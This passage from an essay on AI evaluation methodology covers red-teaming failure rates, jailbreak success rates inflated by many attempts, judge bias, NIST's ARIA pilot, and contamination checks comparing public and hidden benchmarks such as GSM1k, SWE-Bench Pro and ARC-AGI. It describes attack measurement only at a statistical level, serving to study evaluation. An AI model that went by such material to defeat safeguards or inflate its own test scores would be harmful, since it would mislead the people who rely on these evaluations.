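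A confirmed failure proves that the chatbot can fail in that way under the conditions of the attempt, but it doesn't show how often patients will encounter the failure. The pharmacists' 100 failures in 500 attempts may reflect a problem that affects many patients or one that no patient would run into. Visitors to Chatbot Arena also choose their own prompts, so their votes are similarly limited as evidence about other users.

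When the concern is deliberate misuse, the effort a skilled person needs to get a dangerous answer is often more informative than the model's failure rate on random questions. Someone who wants such an answer will search for a way to get it, as a red-teamer does, and can share the method with others.

### Comparing two systems

Failure rates are comparable only if each system gets the same number of chances to fail. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study by Huang and colleagues that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack method and 31% for a rival method on the same model. The study's own method got 392 responses to each request and counted the most promising one, while the rival method got one. Extra attempts raise a success rate just as they raise a test score, so the two percentages don't show which method works better.

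Allowing many tries per request can also hide differences between systems. Suppose system A fails on 1% of tries and system B on 0.5%. With one try per request, A fails twice as often. With 392 tries, A fails at least once on 98% of requests and B on 86%, so the two look much more alike. Organisers can avoid this by reporting results for several limits, such as one, ten and 100 tries.

Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. The average number of tries or minutes per confirmed failure would be a natural measure, and Nie and colleagues reported both. The organiser should assign testers to systems at random and give each tester the same time, tools and pay. Otherwise, a system could look safer because it got weaker testers.

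If each attempt is a single message, the organiser can also run every attempt on every system. This removes differences in the testers' luck and skill, but the attempts have to come from people who were trying to defeat each of the systems. Suppose the pharmacists write 250 questions against chatbot A and 250 against chatbot B, then put all 500 to both:

| Questions | A's failures | B's failures |
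|---|---|---|
| 250 written against A | 60 (24%) | 25 (10%) |
| 250 written against B | 30 (12%) | 50 (20%) |
| All 500 | 90 (18%) | 75 (15%) |

Either chatbot would look much safer than the other if the pharmacists used only the questions written against its rival. With all 500 questions, the gap is three points. The pharmacists also have to include the questions that fooled neither chatbot, since the penalty for BERT appeared when the researchers kept only the successful attempts. Sharing attempts between chatbots works less well for long conversations, because a good tester changes course after each reply.

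The judge can also favour one system. If a system really fails in a share $\alpha$ of attempts, the expected failure rate that a judge reports is

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each fail half of the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge nevertheless reports failure rates of 46% and 60%.

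This can happen because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Out of 100 answers from the first system, it catches 38 of the 50 real failures and wrongly flags 8 acceptable answers, for a total of 46. With the second system, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, for a total of 60. Organisers therefore need to check the judge against people's decisions separately for each system, because a single overall accuracy figure would hide the problem.

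### Three kinds of testing in one pilot

NIST's ARIA pilot put the same applications through model testing, red-teaming and field testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The pilot had three scenarios: discussing television programmes without giving away the plot, planning meals, and giving travel information.

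According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, model testers check whether an application can do what its developer claims, red-teamers try to make it fail, and field testers use it normally so that its good and bad effects can be studied. For an application that plans meals for people with allergies, model testers could ask for a nut-free menu and check that it has no nuts. Red-teamers would try to get the application to recommend nuts to someone with a nut allergy. Field testers would use it to plan their meals as they normally might, and the organisers could count how many received an unsafe recipe.

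Red-teaming and field testing could give very different failure rates for the same application, and both could be correct. NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers* encouraged red-teamers to try each scenario several times, so their conversations were neither independent nor a random sample of ordinary use. Field testing comes closer to measuring how often failures occur in ordinary use. NIST says it can show whether, how often and for whom an interaction had a good or bad effect. But the conditions only imitate real life, and people who know they are in a test may behave differently from customers.

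Professional annotators judged the conversations, and the testers answered questionnaires about their experience. NIST then combined these results in "measurement trees", which it presents as a transparent way to summarise different kinds of data (NIST, 2025). The separate results need to stay visible. If an application recommended an allergen in 20 of 100 red-team conversations and 1 of 100 field conversations, the 10.5% average would describe neither a determined attacker's chances nor an ordinary user's risk.

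The pilot covered only seven applications, so it is better evidence that an organiser can run the three kinds of testing together than that the combined result predicts harm. To check whether it does, NIST would have to follow the applications after release and see whether the ones that did well in the pilot caused fewer problems.

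## How far apart are scores on public and hidden versions of a test?

If publishing a test inflates scores, models should do better on the public version than on an equally difficult hidden one. Some organisers have both versions and can check this. But a model may also score higher on the public questions because they are easier, come from a different source, or happened to be split in a way that favoured it. In the ImageNet retests, accuracy fell by more than ten points, mostly because the new images were harder.

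### GSM8K and GSM1k

The most carefully matched comparison dates from 2024, and the models it tested are now outdated. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) spent about $180,000 on annotators to produce GSM1k, a hidden counterpart to GSM8K with 1,205 new problems. The annotators wrote the problems without help from language models and matched the number of steps in GSM8K's solutions. The researchers then discarded some problems so that the answers were also about as large as GSM8K's.

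In the final version of the paper, the largest drop among 63 models was 8 points. Here are six of the models, with the change in score under the main prompt and under a second prompt:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | −5.4 | −1.3 |
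| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | −1.1 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 18.7% | 21.7% | +3.1 | −6.4 |

The grader marked correct answers wrong if they were in an unexpected format. This is probably why DeepSeek-Math, in the last row, scored only 18.7% on GSM8K with the main prompt and 76.0% with the second. Its gap under the main prompt is therefore weak evidence about its arithmetic, and the same problem may affect the other rows.

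Math-Shepherd's gap is steadier. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.826 \times 0.174}{1319} + \frac{0.754 \times 0.246}{1205}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. The drop of 7.2 points is about 4.4 standard errors. It is one of the largest of 63, so some luck should be expected, but if all 63 gaps were pure chance, the largest drop would typically be only about 2.3 standard errors. Sampling error can't explain this one.

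Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that GSM1k is simply harder than GSM8K. People who had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen other annotators solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 from GSM8K. This suggests GSM1k is no harder, but with only 14 people the difference has a standard error of about 0.4 problems. The researchers also tested two models released before GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two tests, but one of them, GPT-2, got fewer than 1% of the problems right on either test, so a difference in difficulty would hardly have shown in its scores.

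A better check is to look at models that started from the same level. Five other models scored within three points of Math-Shepherd on GSM8K. If GSM1k were much harder, they should have dropped too, but their scores changed by +3.8, +2.2, +0.1, −1.1 and −3.4 points, an average gain of 0.3. Even if the worst of these drops came entirely from difficulty, it would account for less than half of Math-Shepherd's. (The five may have had inflated GSM8K scores themselves, in which case this comparison understates the problem.)

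So Math-Shepherd's GSM8K score was probably several points too high, though not necessarily because it had memorised the questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and Math-Shepherd assigned it a relatively low probability. Math-Shepherd's developers had trained it with a second model that graded steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K's solutions leaked through that second model. Other models' scores may have dropped because their developers trained them on similar problems or chose the version of the model that scored best on GSM8K.

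The order of the models changed too, mostly below the top. Math-Shepherd fell from 12th to 20th. GPT-4o came first on both tests, while GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 3 70B swapped second and third place, but the gaps between them were small enough to be due to chance. GSM8K scores would therefore have been a worse guide for choosing a small open model than for choosing the best model available.

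### Public and commercial tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are one of three parts. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, also describe 276 commercial tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups, and 858 held-out tasks from open-source projects that don't appear in the public part. They published these scores for the first two:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points |
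|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

The public scores in the table come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. Deng and colleagues also report a higher public score of 42.7% for Sonnet 4, and they contrast the higher public scores with commercial scores below 20%. But according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, the runs behind those higher scores had up to 250 turns and no spending cap. Comparing 42.7% with the commercial score of 9.1% would suggest a gap of 34 points, about four times the gap in the table, and most of that increase would come from the looser limits.

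Every model did worse on the commercial tasks. Opus 4.1 moved from third place to first, and Gemini overtook Sonnet 4. These changes in ranking are weak evidence, because Opus's lead on the commercial tasks is 2.1 points, with a standard error of about three points.

The drop in level is harder to dismiss as chance, but a few unusually difficult start-ups could account for much of it. For GPT-5 at high effort, the gap is 10.2 points. Treating the tasks as independent gives a standard error of 2.7 points, which makes the gap nearly four standard errors. But the tasks are grouped by project, and success rates varied from below 10% on some projects to over 50% on others. Suppose GPT-5's true success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points. The public part covers only 11 projects and the commercial part 18, so the standard error of the gap is about $15\sqrt{1/11 +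 1/18} \approx 5.7$ points, which makes the gap less than two standard errors.

Leakage could explain the rest, since the public projects' code was on the web and the start-ups' code was not. The source of the tasks could also explain it, because a start-up's code may have less documentation and odder conventions than a popular open-source project's, which would make it harder for a model that had seen neither. Scale Labs argues that the private tasks give "a more realistic measure of generalization". That may well be true for a company with private code, but it is a claim about the kind of work and could be true even if no public task had leaked.

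More recent figures show a similar gap at much higher scores. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.9% on the public tasks, and Wombatech put it at 47.1% on the commercial ones in June 2026. The 4.8-point gap has a standard error of 3.5 points even if the tasks are independent, and the two runs may have used different harnesses. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, but its estimate doesn't cover the commercial ones, so nobody outside Scale can say which score the faulty tasks lower more.

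The held-out tasks would make a better comparison because they come from the same kind of project as the public ones. Deng and colleagues kept them for this purpose, but Scale Labs says it won't publish the results on its public leaderboards. Even this comparison would miss some leakage, because the held-out projects are also open source. A model may have seen the human fixes for both sets of tasks, which would inflate both scores.

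### Three levels of secrecy in ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles in which the test-taker must work out an unfamiliar rule. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs them, has public tasks that anyone can download, semi-private tasks that it sends to commercial models over APIs, and private tasks that only a few trusted parties can see. It requires zero-data-retention agreements for the semi-private tasks, but accepts that some may leak over time.

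When ARC Prize verifies an outside team's result, it checks whether the public and semi-private scores agree. The permitted gap depends on how difficult the two sets are:

| Version | Which set is easier? | Permitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

A score nine points higher on the public tasks is therefore unremarkable on the first version. On the third, the same gap would be suspicious, because the public tasks are supposed to be harder. It would still pass the check, which is based only on the gap's size, not its direction.

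The three-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 looks too strict. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the test has 120 semi-private tasks, so a score of 50% on them has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If a system's true success rate was 50% on both the public and semi-private tasks, and it scored exactly 50% on the public ones, it would still break the limit by chance about half the time.

ARC Prize also watches whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows over time, since this could mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking too. This is a sensible warning sign, but the gap also narrows when a model solves nearly every task in both sets. A small gap on GSM1k was evidence that a model was uncontaminated, but here it could mean that both sets have leaked, so the size of the gap alone can't show whether there has been a leak.

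Differences in harness can affect scores more than whether the tasks are public or hidden. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the semi-private tasks with the organisation's standard harness. With OpenAI's harness, the same model scored 99.9%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Comparing a developer's own public score with ARC Prize's standard semi-private score could therefore show a gap of 37 points that had nothing to do with secrecy.

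Scores on the private tasks are even harder to compare. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks, but the contest is for open-source systems, so comparing that score with a commercial model's semi-private score means comparing different systems as well as different tasks. Contestants can compare their own system's results on public and hidden tasks. According to ARC Prize, one entrant in the ARC-AGI-3 contest found that checks on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score.

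### Changing familiar tasks slightly

MaxxBench avoids the need for new tasks by altering old ones. It takes 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changes a requirement or the starting code in each, for example by asking for lowercase filenames. It updates the reference solutions and test scripts to match. A model that can really do the original task should handle the change, but one that has learned a particular solution may reproduce it and fail.

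In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported a replication with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5.

The researchers ran each original task four times and each altered task twice. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance on each task's score, but there are still only 89 tasks. Treating each task as a single observation gives standard errors of 6.9 points for DeepSeek's drop and 6.3 for Kimi's, so the drops are about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors. A task-by-task comparison would probably give smaller standard errors, because both versions build on the same 89 tasks. Both drops are probably real, but the 2.5-point difference between them is too small to show that Kimi depends more on familiar tasks.

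*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* suggests that the drops may be due to models overfitting to the original benchmark. The altered tasks may also be harder. Suppose a model that can solve an original task has an 18% chance of failing the altered version, perhaps because it overlooks the new filename rule. DeepSeek's expected score would fall to $75.8 \times 0.82 \approx 62\%$ and Kimi's to about 69%, both close to their actual scores. A fault in an updated test script would also lower scores.

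Someone could separate these explanations by making the same kinds of changes to tasks that no model has seen. If scores fell by 14 points there too, the changes would explain the drop. If they fell by only three, familiarity would explain most of the 14-point drop. Without that comparison, MaxxBench is good evidence that high scores on DeepSWE don't fully carry over to close variants, but weaker evidence about why.

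### Splitting one pool at random

In all these comparisons, someone created or chose the hidden questions separately from the public ones, so the two sets may differ systematically in difficulty or source. Organisers can avoid this by writing all the questions first, then publishing a random half. Kaggle's contests work this way, except that they keep the answers to both parts hidden.

The pharmacists could do this with their 500 questions:

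1. They finish writing and checking all the questions before the split, so that neither half gets more careful editing.
2. They keep related questions together. If five questions concern one drug, all five go into the same half. Otherwise, publishing one could help a chatbot with the others.
3. They assign the groups to the two halves at random, perhaps balancing them by drug class.
4. Before publishing anything, they test several chatbots on both halves and record the gap.
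5. They publish one half, then test later chatbots on both with the same harness and settings.

The fourth step corrects for a split that happened to make one half easier. If the first chatbots score two points higher on the half that the pharmacists later publish, a two-point gap for a later chatbot is no sign of leakage, though a nine-point gap would be more suspicious.

The main difficulty is that the test is small. For a chatbot that scores 80% on both halves, the gap between its scores on 250 public and 250 hidden questions has a standard error of 3.6 points. Publication would have to inflate the public score by about seven points before the pharmacists could be reasonably confident that the score was inflated. To detect an inflation of three points, they would need roughly 1,400 questions in each half, and more if the questions come in related groups.

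A random split also can't detect training toward the test if a developer buys 50,000 practice questions in the same style, because its chatbot will improve on both halves and the gap will stay near zero. The same happens if the hidden half leaks through API logs. A newly written test such as GSM1k has a better chance of exposing this training, provided the new writers don't copy the old test's style too closely. With a new test, however, a difference in difficulty could again explain the gap.

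SWE-Bench Pro could have come close to this design by pooling its 1,589 open-source tasks. It places each project entirely in either the public or the hidden set, so a model can't learn about a hidden task's project from the public tasks. But with 11 projects in one set and 12 in the other, one or two easy projects could produce a gap in scores even if the projects had been divided at random.

### Do hidden tests stay useful for longer?

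A test can also lose its value through saturation, when the best models all get nearly the same score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found no reliable difference in saturation between public and private tests. It concluded that benchmark creators shouldn't rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful.

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected noise. If those models score $s_1$ and $s_5$ on a test of $n$ questions, then

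$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right)$$

The index $S$ is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 when the gap between their scores is much larger than the noise. Akhtar and colleagues classify saturation as high when $S$ is 0.7 or more, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

The formula uses $\sqrt{n}$ where an ordinary standard error would use $n$. Akhtar and colleagues chose it so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results, but it treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The study's formula gives a noise level of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92, or "very high" saturation. With the ordinary formula, the noise is 0.7 points and the index falls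 to 0.14, which is "low" on the study's scale.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters. The benchmarks' ranking by saturation stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of the study's five. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding what share is saturated.

The comparison of public and private tests has a more basic problem: 56 of the benchmarks were public and only four were private. Suppose the index has a standard deviation of 0.35 in both groups. The difference between the group averages would then have a standard error of

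$$0.35\sqrt{\frac{1}{56} + \frac{1}{4}} \approx 0.18$$

The study was likely to detect a difference only if private tests scored at least about 0.36 lower than public ones, which is over a third of the whole scale. It could easily have missed a substantial benefit from secrecy. The result is therefore too imprecise to reject the idea that public tests saturate faster, although Akhtar and colleagues write that it does.

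The two labels are also crude. The 60 benchmarks include FrontierMath, ARC-AGI, GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD, which all hide at least some questions or answers. Those five are more than the study counted as hidden, so it must have labelled at least one partly hidden test as public.

The evidence about age and size is somewhat stronger. Larger tests tended to be less saturated, even after the researchers controlled for other properties, which makes sense because more questions can distinguish models of similar ability. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the more consistent predictors in the combined analysis.

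Saturation and leakage can each occur without the other. If five chatbots know almost every drug interaction, they will all score around 98% on the pharmacists' hidden test, even if no question has leaked. Their scores would be correct but too close together to rank them. On a leaked test, the scores can stay far apart if only one developer's model has been exposed to the answers. The test would then appear to separate the models well but would rank the wrong one first.

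The index doesn't show whether a test is saturated for good reasons or bad ones. It can also be high when scores are not, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, had an index of 0.99 when its top models scored about 79%. Those models may be stuck at a similar level of ability, or the questions they still get wrong may be faulty.

Organisers who want to know why a test has saturated need fresh questions of the same kind. If the chatbots also score 98% on the new questions, they have learned the material and the pharmacists should write a harder test. If their scores drop to 85% and older chatbots' scores don't drop, the high scores came at least partly from familiarity with the old questions.
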